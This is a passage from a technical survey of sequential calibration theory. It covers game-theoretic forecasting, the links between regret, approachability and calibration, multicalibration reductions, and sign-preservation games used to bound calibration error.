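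Vovk instead derives the randomised result from the deterministic one. The forecaster replaces the sceptic's bet at each forecast with a weighted average of the bets at nearby forecasts, using weights that vary continuously with the forecast. Levin's argument yields a forecast at which this smoothed bet gains almost nothing, and the forecaster then picks one of the nearby forecasts at random, using the weights as probabilities. The forecaster never has to choose among more forecasts than there are outcomes, and these forecasts can be as close together as the forecaster likes. Foster and Hart's almost deterministic procedure smooths the recorded errors in the same way.

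In Vovk's version of the game, the guarantee is about actual capital, not expected values. After seeing the outcome but before the draw, the forecaster bets against the random number generator. In the example, if it rains, the forecaster bets on 0.499, winning 0.5 if that number is drawn and losing 0.5 otherwise, which nearly matches the sceptic's gain or loss. By allowing the sceptic a smaller expected gain each day, the forecaster can keep the sceptic's capital at no more than (1 + ε) times its own, for any chosen ε > 0. The sceptic can then become rich only if the forecaster also becomes rich by betting on the draws, which would be evidence that the draws were not random.

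### Betting strategies from probability theory

A forecaster can defend against any continuous betting strategy, so it is useful to know which laws of probability can be written as betting strategies. Vovk and colleagues conjectured that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous betting strategy. In *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*, Frongillo (2025) proves a minimax theorem that supplies betting strategies for many such results at once.

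The theorem compares the highest probability that an event can have, under any distribution that makes the available bets unprofitable on average, with the smallest starting capital that lets a gambler finish with at least 1 whenever the event happens. Frongillo proves that the two are equal for any finite number of rounds, provided that each round's bets are combinations of finitely many basic ones and satisfy some technical conditions.

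Frongillo illustrates the two prices with the problem that Pascal and Fermat discussed in 1654. A player must win two more games, each at even odds, to receive a prize of 100. Fermat counted the possible results and found one winning case in four, so the position is worth 25. Pascal worked backwards, as Frongillo's proof does. A gambler with 25 can stake it all on the first game, then stake the resulting 50 on the second, and finish with exactly 100 if the player wins both.

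In a larger example, the outcomes are 100 numbers between −1 and 1, and the gambler can buy any positive multiple of each number at a price of zero. If no such bet is profitable on average, a standard inequality from probability theory implies that the numbers' sum reaches 30 with probability at most about 0.011. By Frongillo's theorem, the gambler can therefore multiply their capital by about 90 whenever the sum reaches 30.

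The proof does not construct the strategies. An explicit strategy was already known for this example, but Frongillo reports no obvious candidate for a similar inequality about random matrices. The theorem also leaves open the case of infinitely many rounds, so it does not cover the strong law of large numbers. It does not settle Vovk and colleagues' conjecture either, because it has no forecaster and does not show that the bets can vary continuously with a forecast.

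### A market with infinitely many traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses Brouwer's theorem to defend against infinitely many bettors at once. Its goal is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. For each statement, there is a ticket that is priced between 0 and 1 and pays 1 if the statement is true. The bettors, called traders, are computer programs that run in polynomial time. Each day, a trader specifies how many tickets it wants on each statement, as a continuous function of the prices.

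A market maker adds up the orders and sets prices at which the combined trade cannot make money. Let v be the list of prices and D(v) the list of total orders, negative where the traders want to sell. The market maker considers the map that sends each price to

price + order, cut off at 0 and 1

This is a continuous map from a cube into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem the map leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, a statement that the traders want to buy must cost 1, or the map would raise its price. A statement they want to sell must cost 0. The combined trade therefore cannot make money, whichever statements are true. This is the endpoint rule for yes/no events, applied to many statements at once.

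To make the prices computable, the market maker searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the traders can gain at most 2^(−n) on day n. Their total gain therefore never exceeds 1.

With infinitely many traders, the market maker also has to keep the total orders finite. It includes only the first n traders on day n and represents trader k by several copies, with loss limits of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The copy with limit b has weight 2^(−k−b), so the copies of all traders together cannot lose more than 2.

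Suppose some trader could make unlimited profits while never risking more than a fixed amount. One of its copies would have a high enough loss limit to make the same trades, and its profits, multiplied by a fixed positive weight, would also grow without limit. The other copies could reduce the combined profit by at most 2, so it would eventually exceed 1, which the market maker has ruled out. Therefore, no trader can exploit the market.

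Garrabrant and colleagues derive a form of calibration from this. If the market keeps pricing statements from a suitable sequence at around 70 percent, the share that turn out to be true repeatedly comes close to 70 percent, though it may move away in between. The search for prices makes the algorithm far too slow for practical use. With a single yes/no event, the forecaster can find a suitable price by repeatedly halving an interval, but the market maker has to find a fixed point in a cube with one dimension for every statement the traders mention.

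## Approachability, regret and calibration derived from one another

A line of work related to the betting game studies a player's regret, which is how much better the player would have done with some simple change of behaviour. An algorithm for any one of regret minimisation, approachability and calibration yields algorithms for the other two. These conversions show where some of the earlier forecasting rules come from, though several of the conversions lose speed.

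### External and internal regret

In each round t, a player chooses one of A actions and then learns the amount uₜ(a) that each action a would have earned. The external regret for action b is the average over rounds of uₜ(b) minus what the player earned in round t. If every external regret is at most zero, the player would not have earned more by using the same action in every round.

Bernstein and Shimkin recount in *Response-Based Approachability and its Application to Generalized No-Regret Algorithms* (2013) that Blackwell used approachability in 1954 to derive a strategy with vanishing external regret, before James Hannan's paper on the subject appeared.

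Internal regret makes a finer comparison, with one number for each ordered pair of actions:

R(a, b) = (1/T) × sum of uₜ(b) − uₜ(a) over the rounds in which the player chose a

R(a, b) is the gain per round from replacing a with b every time and leaving all other choices unchanged. Swap regret allows a separate replacement for each action. For each a, it takes the largest R(a, b), or zero if none is positive, and sums these over all a.

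Calibration requires the finer comparison, swap regret. Here the actions are forecasts, and the earnings are the negative of the squared error. In the alternating weather of the first section, one forecaster said 10 percent before every dry day and 90 percent before every wet one. The average squared error is 0.01, while the best constant forecast, 50 percent, has an average of 0.25, so every external regret is negative. But replacing 10 percent with 0 would reduce the squared error by 0.01 on half the days, and replacing 90 percent with 100 would reduce it by the same amount on the other half. The swap regret is therefore 0.01, the square of the calibration score, 0.1.

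### A fixed point from linear equations

To control internal regret, the player uses a vector payoff with one entry for each pair of actions (a, b). When the player chooses a, entry (a, b) is u(b) − u(a) for each b, and all other entries are 0. The average vector payoff is the list of internal regrets, and the target set is the negative orthant. The response condition holds because a player who knows the opponent's mixed action can choose a best reply, and replacing it with another action would not improve the expected payoff. Bernstein and Shimkin credit this formulation, and explicit strategies for it, to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell.

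Blackwell's strategy weights each entry by the positive part of the regret so far. Write w(a, b) for this weight and x(a) for the probability of choosing a. The half-space condition requires

sum over a and b of x(a) w(a, b) (u(b) − u(a)) ≤ 0

for every possible list of earnings u. The player does not know u, so the safest course is to make the coefficient of each u(b) zero. Collecting terms gives one equation for each action b:

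sum over a of x(a) w(a, b) = x(b) × sum over c of w(b, c)

If we think of regret as moving probability from one action to another, the equation means that as much flows into b as out of it. Dividing the weights by a large enough number turns them into probabilities of jumping from a to b, with the remaining probability going to staying at a. These probabilities form a stochastic matrix, and x is its stationary distribution, which a further jump leaves unchanged.

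Brouwer's theorem guarantees that x exists, since a jump maps the set of probability distributions continuously into itself. Because this map is linear, the player can find its fixed point by solving A linear equations, which avoids the difficulty of finding fixed points in general.

Suppose a commuter has three routes and has recorded these positive regrets, in minutes per day:

| Route taken | Replace with A | Replace with B | Replace with C |
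|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | |

The equations are 3x(A) = x(C), 3x(B) = 2x(A) and x(C) = x(A) + 3x(B), so the commuter should take route A with probability 3/14, B with probability 2/14 and C with probability 9/14. The weighted sum is then zero whatever tomorrow's traffic is like.

If earnings lie between 0 and 1, each round changes at most A − 1 entries by at most 1 each. Expanding the square as before shows that the expected sum of squared positive regrets is at most (A − 1)/T, so expected swap regret is below A/√T. When all players in a repeated game control internal regret this way, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

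For external regret, the vector payoff has only A entries and the equations have an explicit solution. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to its positive external regret. This rule is called regret matching.

### From internal regret to calibration

Perchet traces the step from internal regret to calibration to Foster and Vohra. It rests on an identity for a single forecast value. Suppose the forecaster announced p on n days, and it rained on a fraction f of them. For any alternative forecast q,

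(y − p)² − (y − q)² = (q − p)(2y − p − q)

The right-hand side is linear in y, so summing over the n days amounts to replacing y with its average f and multiplying by n:

sum of (y − p)² − (y − q)² = n × ((f − p)² − (f − q)²)

In the first section's ten-day record, it rained on three of the six days with a 70 percent forecast. The squared errors on those days total 1.74. Forecasts of 50 percent would have reduced the total to 1.50, and the difference of 0.24 is 6 × 0.2².

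Now let q be the grid value closest to f. On a grid with spacing 1/N, (f − q)² is at most 1/(4N²). Dividing by T and adding up over all forecast values gives

squared calibration score ≤ swap regret + 1/(4N²)

A forecaster can treat the grid values as actions, use the negative squared error as the reward, and draw each forecast from the stationary distribution.

However, using the general bound on swap regret gives a slower rate than Hart's and Foster's proofs. With about N actions, that bound is of order N/√T, so the best grid has about T^(1/6) values and the ordinary calibration score is of order T^(−1/6), compared with T^(−1/3) in those proofs.

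Perchet recovers the loss by comparing each forecast only with its neighbours on the grid. This is enough, because a frequency that is closer to p than to either neighbour is closer to p than to any other grid value. Replacing a forecast with its neighbour changes the squared error by at most about 2/N, so the regrets shrink as the grid becomes finer. For yes/no events, Perchet's bound is that the largest value over all forecasts of

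share of days with forecast p × (|f − p| − half the grid spacing)

has an expected value of at most 1/√T, however fine the grid.

On Foster's grid of bin midpoints, this method recovers Foster's rule. The regret for not moving up one bin is 2/N times the bin's excess, and the regret for not moving down is 2/N times its deficit. The jumps therefore go up from a bin with an excess, go down from a bin with a deficit, and never leave a bin with neither. If a bin with an excess lies just below one with a deficit, the jumps stay within that pair. In a stationary distribution, the lower bin's probability times its excess equals the upper bin's probability times its deficit, which is Foster's formula.

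### From calibration to approachability

Conversely, a player with a calibrated forecaster can approach any closed convex set S that satisfies the response condition. The forecaster gives a probability distribution p over the opponent's next action, and the player responds with a mixed action x(p) for which g(x(p), p) lies in S. Bernstein and Shimkin attribute an explicit algorithm of this kind to a 2009 paper by Perchet.

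To see why it works, take the rounds with forecast p and let f(p) list how often the opponent used each action in them. The player's average expected payoff in those rounds is g(x(p), f(p)). If no payoff vector is longer than L, this differs from g(x(p), p), which lies in S, by at most L times the size of f(p) − p. Because S is convex, the average of the points g(x(p), p), weighted by how often each forecast occurred, is also in S. Therefore

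distance from S ≤ L × calibration score + noise of order 1/√T

where the noise comes from the random draws of the player's actions.

In the guessing game, where the shares of missed heads and missed tails should each be at most 1/4, the guesser names heads with the forecast probability. Suppose heads came up in 64 percent of the rounds with a 60 percent forecast. The guesser named heads with probability 0.6, so the expected share of missed heads in those rounds is 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.256, and the expected share of missed tails is 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216. Both would have been 0.24 if heads had come up in exactly 60 percent of those rounds. The forecasting error of 0.04 therefore puts the payoff only 0.006 outside the target.

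Approaching a set through calibration is slow. Against an opponent with B actions, Mannor and Stoltz's forecaster converges at a rate of order T^(−1/(B+1)), while Blackwell's own strategy converges at order 1/√T for any B. The derivation proves that approachability follows from calibration, but a player who can find closest points in the set has no reason to use this method.

Bernstein and Shimkin keep the replies and drop the forecasts. Their algorithm replies to a hypothetical mixed action of the opponent. Let m be the average expected payoff so far and m* the average of a list of ideal payoffs, all in S. In each round:

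1. Consider the zero-sum game in which the player wants to make (m* − m)·g(x, y) large. Play an optimal mixed action x for this game, and let y* be an optimal mixed action for the opponent.
2. Find a reply x* to y* for which g(x*, y*) is in S, and add this vector to the list of ideal payoffs.

By the minimax theorem, (m* − m)·g(x, b) is at least the value of the game for every action b, and (m* − m)·g(x*, y*) is at most that value. The actual payoff therefore moves m towards m* at least as much as the ideal payoff moves m* away. Expanding the square of the difference between the two running sums gives a cross term that is never positive, so after T rounds

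distance between m and m* ≤ ρ/√T

where ρ is the greatest distance between any two payoffs. Since m* lies in S, m is at least as close to S. The player never has to find a closest point. This helps when S has a complicated shape but good replies are easy to compute, as in Bernstein and Shimkin's examples of minimising regret under side constraints.

### A learning algorithm picks the half-space

Blackwell's strategy uses the point of S closest to the average payoff so far to determine each round's half-space. Abernethy and colleagues show that any regret-minimising algorithm can choose the half-space instead.

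In each round of online linear optimisation, a learner picks a point θₜ from a bounded convex set K, then sees a loss vector fₜ and incurs the loss fₜ·θₜ. The regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single point of K in hindsight. Standard algorithms keep it to order √T.

Suppose first that S is a convex cone, such as the negative orthant, which contains all sums and non-negative multiples of its members. The polar cone of S consists of all vectors θ with θ·z ≤ 0 for every z in S. Each such θ defines a half-space containing S. For the negative orthant, the polar cone is the set of lists of non-negative weights. The distance of any point z from S can be written in terms of these half-spaces:

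distance of z from S = largest θ·z over all θ in the polar cone of length at most 1

The learner's set K consists of these vectors θ. In each round:

1. The learner picks θₜ.
2. A half-space oracle, a subroutine that solves the round's small game, returns a mixed action with θₜ·g ≤ 0 against every opposing action.
3. The player observes the payoff gₜ and gives the learner the cost vector −gₜ.

The oracle keeps every θₜ·gₜ at or below zero, so the learner's total cost is never negative. The best fixed θ has a total cost of −T times the distance from the average payoff to S. This distance is therefore at most the regret divided by T.

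If S is not a cone, the player appends a coordinate equal to 1 to every payoff and every vector in S, then uses the cone generated by the extended vectors of S. The bound on the distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + ‖S‖, where ‖S‖ is the length of the longest vector in S.

An approachability algorithm can also be turned into a regret-minimising one. Let the payoff vector be (f·x, −f). Its inner product with (1, x′) is f·x − f·x′, the regret in that round for not having chosen x′. The target set contains the vectors for which this product is at most zero for every x′ in K. The response condition holds because a player who knows f can choose the x in K that minimises the loss f·x.

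### Calibration by gradient descent

Abernethy and colleagues use this method to build a calibrated forecaster for yes/no events, such as rain. Because the calibration score is a sum of absolute values, it equals the largest value of θ·(average payoff) over all lists θ of weights between −1 and 1. The best θ in hindsight assigns +1 to forecasts after which it rained more often than predicted and −1 to those after which it rained less often.

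The learner is online gradient descent, which starts with every weight at zero and takes small steps of size η against the latest cost. On a grid with spacing 1/N, each day goes as follows:

1. The forecaster applies the formula described earlier to the current weights and randomises between two neighbours. This keeps the expected θ·payoff at or below 1/(2N).
2. After the outcome, it adds η × (probability of announcing p) × (y − p) to the weight of each forecast p that it might have announced.
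3. It cuts off any weight that has passed −1 or 1.

Step 2 of the published listing subtracts the payoff, but a descent step has to add it, because the loss in this reduction is minus the payoff.

Suppose the grid is 0, 0.2, ..., 1, the weights are +0.6 at 0.4 and −0.3 at 0.6, and η is 0.03. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3. The expected product is 0.04 whether or not it rains, which is within the permitted 0.1. If it rains, the weights become 0.606 and −0.292.

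The expected calibration score is at most 1/(2N) plus a constant times √(N/T), so setting N near the cube root of T gives the usual bound of order T^(−1/3). Only the two neighbours' weights change each day, so the daily work, including finding them, grows with log N rather than N.

The cut-off allows the weights to come from running totals. Without a limit, the totals can magnify the small error in step 1, which is why Foster and Hart divide them by the number of days. With weights between −1 and 1, that error adds at most 1/(2N) to the score.

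### Gradient equilibrium

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues added a fourth problem, gradient equilibrium, to the three that can be derived from one another. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani had introduced it in 2025. In each round, a player chooses a point θₜ and then sees the gradient of that round's loss at θₜ. The player's goal is to make the average gradient tend to zero. If the loss is the squared error (y − θ)², the gradient is −2 times the residual, so the average residual must also tend to zero.

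Gradient descent with a constant step η drives the average gradient towards zero for suitable losses. Each step changes θ by −η times the gradient, so the sum of all the gradients is the first θ minus the last, divided by η. The average gradient therefore approaches zero if the distance between the first and last θ grows more slowly than the number of steps. This happens if the gradients are bounded and, at every point further than some distance h from the origin, a step against the gradient does not point outwards.

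Neither low regret nor gradient equilibrium implies the other. If wet and dry days alternate, forecasting 0 before every wet day and 1 before every dry day gives an average residual of zero, but a squared error of 1 a day, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of one half. Conversely, if the loss is always |θ| and the player chooses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the average regret tends to zero, but the gradient is 1 in every round.

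The problems are equivalent in the sense that an algorithm for one, used as a black box, yields an algorithm for the other. Lee and colleagues prove this for gradient equilibrium and approachability, in both directions, with the error growing by at most a constant factor.

Gradient equilibrium becomes an approachability problem when the vector payoff is minus the gradient and the target is the origin. For a given half-space, the player keeps the payoff inside by moving far enough in the direction of the half-space's weights.

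For the converse, let the target S be a cone. The gradient-equilibrium algorithm proposes a point, the player moves it to the closest point of the polar cone, and the half-space oracle turns that closest point into a mixed action. The algorithm then receives minus the payoff as its gradient. If the proposed point was outside the polar cone, the player adds a correction to this gradient, in the direction from the closest point to the proposed one. All these corrections lie in S, and so does their average. When the average gradient tends to zero, the average payoff approaches the average correction. The proof therefore gives a point of S near the average payoff, as in Bernstein and Shimkin's algorithm, whereas Abernethy and colleagues' learner rules out every half-space that would separate the average payoff from S.

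This conversion requires a call to the oracle and a projection onto the polar cone in every round, and an extra dimension if S is not a cone. But it lets researchers apply methods from one field in another. Lee and colleagues obtain a regret-minimising algorithm with a fixed step size of 1, which achieves the optimal order 1/√T without needing T or the size of the costs in advance.

The extra dimension is sometimes unavoidable. In one dimension, gradient descent reaches gradient equilibrium at rate 1/T, while no algorithm can guarantee an average regret below order 1/√T. No general conversion from regret to approachability can therefore keep both the dimension and the rate. Combining the new reductions with older ones gives the links to calibration, but Lee and colleagues note that Perchet's reductions can be inefficient.

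### Learning which test to guard against

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, published in April, apply the same division of labour to forecasts judged by many tests at once. In multicalibration, the weight on a residual may depend on side information x, such as the season, as well as on the forecast. The error for a test h is the sum over rounds of the expected value of h(xₜ, pₜ)·(yₜ − pₜ). Outcomes and forecasts may be vectors in d dimensions. In each round:

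1. A regret-minimising learner picks a test hₜ from the permitted class.
2. The forecaster finds a lottery over forecasts for which the expected value of hₜ(xₜ, p)·(y − p) is at most εₜ for every outcome y.
3. After the outcome, the learner's gain for each test h is the expected value of h(xₜ, pₜ)·(yₜ − pₜ).

For every test h in the class, the result is

multicalibration error for h ≤ regret against h + sum of the εₜ

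The tests that the learner picked gained at most the sum of the εₜ in total, because the forecaster guarded against each of them. By the definition of regret, h gained at most the learner's regret more than those tests did.

Step 2 is an expected variational inequality, which Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues solve in time polynomial in the dimension and in log(1/ε). The test may be discontinuous in the forecast, and the forecaster does not need a grid or a fixed point. With n tests and the multiplicative weights algorithm as the learner, the error is of order √(T log n), and the time per round is polynomial in n and d.

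This bound applies to each test separately. The ordinary calibration error sums the absolute errors of many such tests, one for each forecast value. For yes/no events, the same method bounds this sum by about T^(2/3).

Farina and Perdomo also show that no method can avoid step 2, because any efficient multicalibrated forecaster can be used to solve the expected variational inequality for h. If one holds x fixed and responds to each of the forecaster's lotteries with the outcome that maximizes the error for h, the average of the lotteries over many rounds is a solution.

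The reduction explains some older algorithms. Farina and Perdomo show that K29's kernel-weighted sum of past residuals is, up to a positive factor, the test that follow-the-regularised-leader, a standard learner, would pick from the kernel's class. They also cut the running time over T rounds of an algorithm for finitely many tests from order T³ to nearly order T by replacing only its method for step 2. Because the learner can be any regret-minimising algorithm, a doctor whose patients' outcomes arrive after unpredictable delays can use one designed for late feedback.

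Their other reduction goes from forecasts back to decisions. Suppose a player chooses a point z from a convex set, and a loss vector ℓ then determines the loss ℓ·z. The player forecasts ℓ and chooses σ(p), the best point for the forecast p. Let φ be a rule that replaces each choice z with φ(z). The regret for not following φ is at most the multicalibration error for the test

h(p) = σ(p) − φ(σ(p))

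because σ(p) is the best choice for p, which makes p·h(p) at most zero. If φ ranges over constant rules, this controls external regret, and if it ranges over all rules, it controls swap regret. The usual method, due to Gordon, Greenwald and Marks, has a learner pick a rule φ and then looks for a fixed point of φ, which for finitely many actions is the stationary distribution computed for the commuter. The forecasting method needs no such fixed point, and a player who wants protection only against certain replacements can ask the forecaster to pass only the corresponding tests.

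## How fast the calibration error can be made to grow more slowly than T

Most of the forecasters described so far guarantee a calibration error of order T^(2/3), although their proofs use different theorems. The exponent comes from a trade-off. On a grid of N values, the guaranteed error is of order

√(NT) + T/N

Blackwell's strategy keeps the Euclidean length of the list of N running totals at order √T. Their absolute values therefore add up to at most order √(NT), and rounding adds T/N. These two terms are equal when N is the cube root of T. Over a million days, this gives 100 forecast values and an error of order 10,000.

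An adversary who tosses a fair coin every day forces an error of at least order √T. The forecaster's best reply is to say 50 percent every day, and the number of wet days then differs from T/2 by about 0.4√T on average, or 400 in a million days. For two decades after Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper, nobody improved on either the upper or the lower bound.

### Merging and covering up

An adversary could try to force more error by changing the chance of rain. Suppose it divides a million days into 100 epochs of 10,000 days and makes the chance of rain 1 percent in the first epoch, 2 percent in the second, and so on. As with Hart's rounding strategy, a forecaster who announces these probabilities makes a separate random error at each value, and the errors add up to about 3,100.

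But the forecaster doesn't have to announce them. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) describes two ways to avoid most of the error. One is to merge the epochs by announcing the average chance of rain, 50.5 percent, every day. The final error is then only about 330, because all the noise goes into a single total.

The adversary can exploit merging by abandoning its plan early. After 250,000 days, it has rained on about 32,500 days, while the forecasts implied 126,250. If the adversary keeps every remaining day dry, this error of about 94,000 cannot shrink. The same strategy works against any forecaster. When the error reaches some level B, either the positive totals or the negative totals make up at least half of it. If the positive totals do, the adversary makes it rain every day from then on. No later residual is negative, so an error of at least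 B/2 remains at the end. Qiao and Valiant call this early stopping. With it, the adversary only has to make the error large at some point in the game.

The forecaster can also cover up old errors by making new ones in the opposite direction. Suppose it has been forecasting a 50 percent chance of rain and has seen 30 more wet days than those forecasts implied. If the chance of rain now falls to 25 percent, the forecaster can keep saying 50 percent. Each day then reduces the surplus by an expected 0.25, so the surplus is gone after about 120 days. If the chance of rain rises to 75 percent instead, saying 50 percent would add an expected 0.25 a day to the surplus.

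The adversary can therefore protect an error by sidestepping, that is, by raising the chance of rain after a surplus and lowering it after a shortage. It might go from 1/2 to 3/4, then to 5/8, and so on, always staying on the side where the forecaster cannot cover up any earlier error. But each move halves the range of probabilities still available. In a game of a million days, the range is only a millionth wide after about 20 moves, and the forecaster can use one forecast for every remaining day. Protecting every error this way forces at best an error of order √(T log T). To force a larger error, the adversary has to let the forecaster cover up some errors so that it can create more.

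### The sign-preservation game

Qiao and Valiant turned the question of how many errors the adversary can protect into a two-player game on a row of k empty cells. In each of at most s rounds, the pointer chooses an empty cell and the labeller puts a plus or a minus in it. Each new sign removes every plus to its right and every minus to its left. The pointer tries to maximize the number of signs that remain at the end.

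Each cell stands for a chance of rain, rising from left to right, and each round stands for an epoch. A plus means the epoch ended with more rain than predicted at forecasts near that probability, and a minus means it ended with less. A sign disappears exactly when the forecaster could offset the corresponding error.

With seven cells and three rounds, the pointer can preserve all three signs. It starts with cell 4. If the labeller puts a plus there, the pointer next chooses cell 6. If that gets a minus, the pointer chooses cell 5, which is to the right of the plus and to the left of the minus. This binary search preserves t signs in t rounds on a board of 2^t − 1 cells.

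For longer games, the pointer can nest this strategy. On 255 cells, binary search preserves all eight signs placed in eight rounds. On a larger board, made of 255 blocks of 255 cells each, the pointer plays eight rounds within a block, treats the majority sign there as the sign of the whole block, and uses binary search to choose the next block. All the blocks' signs survive, and so do the individual signs that agree with them. At least four signs survive in each of the first seven blocks and all eight in the last, so at least 36 of the 64 survive. Each further level of nesting multiplies the number of rounds by 8 and the number of preserved signs by at least 4.5.

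To turn a strategy for the pointer into an adversary, suppose the pointer can preserve on the order of k^β signs in k^α rounds. The adversary plays k^α epochs of T/k^α days, taking the chance of rain in each epoch from the cell that the pointer chooses. The forecaster has two options in each epoch:

- It can make at least half of its forecasts outside the cell, at a distance of order 1/k or more from the true probability. This produces an error of order T/k^(α+1), which the adversary locks in by early stopping.
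- It can mostly make forecasts inside the cell. Chance then leaves an error of order √(T/k^α) there, up to a logarithmic factor. About k^β of these errors survive to the end.

Choosing k to make the two totals equal gives an error of order T^c, again up to a logarithmic factor, where

c = (2β + 1)/(α + 2β + 2)

This exponent is more than 1/2 when β is more than α/2, that is, when the number of preserved signs grows faster than the square root of the number of rounds. For the nested boards, α is about 0.375 and β about 0.271, so every forecaster has an expected error of order at least T^0.528 against this adversary. This was the first lower bound above √T. The formula cannot give an exponent above 3/5, even if the pointer could preserve a fixed share of k signs in k rounds.

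### Using a cell again

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, changed the rules so that the game also leads to better forecasters. In their version, the pointer may choose a cell again after its sign has been removed, and the labeller may choose which removable signs to remove. In the seven-cell game below, the labeller always removes every removable sign.

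| Round | Cell chosen | Chance of rain | Signs removed | Sign placed | Board afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% | none | + | · · · + · · · |
| 2 | 6 | 75% | none | − | · · · + · − · |
| 3 | 5 | 62.5% | none | + | · · · + + − · |
| 4 | 2 | 25% | + in cells 4 and 5 | − | · − · · · − · |
| 5 | 4 | 50% | − in cell 2 | + | · · · + · − · |

In round 4, rain becomes less likely, and the forecaster uses the dry days to work off its surpluses at 50 and 62.5 percent. The shortage at 75 percent stays, because forecasting 75 percent on such days would increase it. In round 5, the chance of rain is back at 50 percent, so the forecaster can make up the shortage at 25 percent. Cell 4 is empty again and can take a new sign, which the original rules would not allow.

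Dagan and colleagues also improved the conversion into an adversary, which now forces an error of order T^((β+1)/(α+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Qiao and Valiant's adversary stops the game when forecasts are far from the true probability, so the error from one such epoch must match the total from all the preserved signs. The new adversary counts such an error as a sign and continues the game, so the error only has to match that of one ordinary epoch. This conversion alone would raise the exponent for the nested boards from 0.528 to about 0.535.

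The exponent would be 2/3 if the pointer could preserve a fixed share of k signs in k rounds. Dagan and colleagues proved that it cannot, and that a forecaster can therefore make the calibration error grow more slowly than T^(2/3).

Their own lower bound is T^0.54389, and it uses a pointer who never looks at the signs. On four cells, this pointer first chooses cell 2 or 3 at random and then cell 1 or 4 at random. The second choice is equally likely to fall on either side of the first, so whichever sign the labeller puts in the first cell survives with probability 1/2. The sign in the second cell always survives, because the game is over. The general construction depends on two whole numbers d and j. It has

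- s = C(d, j) rounds, where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from d
- k = s × 2^(d−j) cells
- a probability of at least 2^(−j) that any given sign survives, whatever the labeller does.

The four-cell game has d = 2 and j = 1. In the resulting calibration game, the expected error is at least on the order of the survival probability times the smaller of √(Ts) and T/k. Setting j to about 15 percent of d gives the exponent 0.54389.

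This pointer does not depend on the signs, so the adversary can draw the whole sequence of outcomes before the first day. Qiao and Valiant's adversary has to react to the forecasts, so this was also the first lower bound above √T for an oblivious adversary.

### Storing bias on purpose

The improved upper bound starts from Hart's minimax argument, in which the forecaster knows each day's chance of rain. The calibration error then has two parts, one from rounding the forecasts (the bias) and one from chance. Using fewer than T^(1/3) distinct forecast values would reduce the part from chance, but plain rounding would then add more than T^(2/3) to the error. Dagan and colleagues' forecaster uses fewer values and cancels much of the bias by playing the labeller in several sign-preservation games.

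Dai and Fishelson use a simplified version of this forecaster. Each cell stands for a short interval of probabilities. If today's chance of rain falls in a cell that the labeller has marked with a plus, the forecaster announces the lower end of the interval and stores bias as a small expected surplus of rain. If the cell has a minus, the forecaster announces the upper end and stores a small expected shortage.

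Suppose the interval from 50 to 56.25 percent has a plus, and the chance of rain is 54 percent. The forecaster announces 50 percent, which adds 0.04 to the stored bias, and 100 such days add 4. If the chance of rain later falls to 30 percent, the forecaster announces 50 percent again and removes 0.2 a day, so after 15 days the stored bias is down to 1, which is small enough to leave alone. Every day, the forecaster first looks for old bias it can remove and stores new bias only if it finds none.

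Each cell has a limit on how much bias it may hold. When a cell reaches its limit, the forecaster switches to another game with a different limit or narrower intervals. The bias left at the end is therefore at most about the number of remaining signs times the limit, summed over the games, so the calibration error is small if the labeller keeps few signs on the board. Dagan and colleagues show that if the labeller can keep the number of signs to order k^(1−ε) after k rounds on k cells, a forecaster can keep the calibration error to order T^(2/3 − ε/18).

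It remains to find such a labeller. Dagan and colleagues look for a bound of the form k^α s^β on the signs left after s rounds, with α + β below 1. The natural approach is to split the board into two halves and use the same strategy in each. If each half gets s/2 of the moves, adding the two bounds gives 2^(1−α−β) times the bound for the whole board. This is slightly too much, so the labeller has to save some constant factor. Where the saving comes from depends on how the pointer plays:

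- If one half gets at least two thirds of the moves, the sum of the two bounds is smaller than for an even split, which is enough.
- If the pointer moves back and forth between well-filled halves, moves on the right remove the minuses on the left, and moves on the left remove the pluses on the right.
- If the pointer fills the left half and then moves to the right for good, only the minuses on the left disappear. The labeller then favours minuses on the right. There is room for these because the earlier minuses are gone, and fewer new pluses join the ones that survived on the left.

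The labeller can't know whether the pointer will ever go back to the left half, so it guesses how long the current phase will last. When a guess turns out too low, it starts again with a larger one. The proof shows that some ε above zero works but does not calculate it.

### An efficient algorithm and an explicit exponent

Dagan and colleagues' forecaster needs to know the chance of rain, and Hart's minimax step removes this need only by showing that a suitable strategy exists. In July 2026, Zhang replaced that step with a calculation. The forecaster keeps the machinery of stored bias but feeds it an estimate of the chance of rain, which it chooses by a form of Blackwell's strategy. For each forecast value p, it records R(p), the sum of outcome minus estimate over the days on which it announced p. Each day then has four steps:

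1. For every candidate estimate x on a grid with spacing 1/√T, work out which forecast D(x) the stored-bias procedure would announce if the chance of rain were x.
2. Find a lottery over the candidates that keeps the expected value of R(D(x)) × (y − x) close to zero or below, whether or not it rains.
3. Draw an estimate x from the lottery and announce D(x).
4. After the outcome, add y − x to the record for that forecast.

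In a game of 10,000 days, the spacing is 0.01. Suppose the procedure would announce 50 percent for an estimate of 0.56 and 62.5 percent for an estimate of 0.57, and the records for these two forecasts are +6 and −3. The forecaster can draw 0.56 with probability 1/3 and 0.57 with probability 2/3. If y is the outcome, the expected product of the record and the outcome minus the estimate is 2(y − 0.56) − 2(y − 0.57), which is 0.02 whether y is 0 or 1. This is Foster and Hart's hedging rule applied to estimates instead of forecasts.

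Each residual is the sum of x − p and y − x. The stored-bias procedure controls the sums of x − p for any sequence of estimates, even wrong ones. The lottery controls the sums of y − x. Expanding the square as before shows that the expected sum of the squared records is at most of order T. Since the procedure uses slightly fewer than T^(1/3) different forecasts, these records add less than T^(2/3) to the error. Zhang's bound matches that of Dagan and colleagues up to a logarithmic factor.

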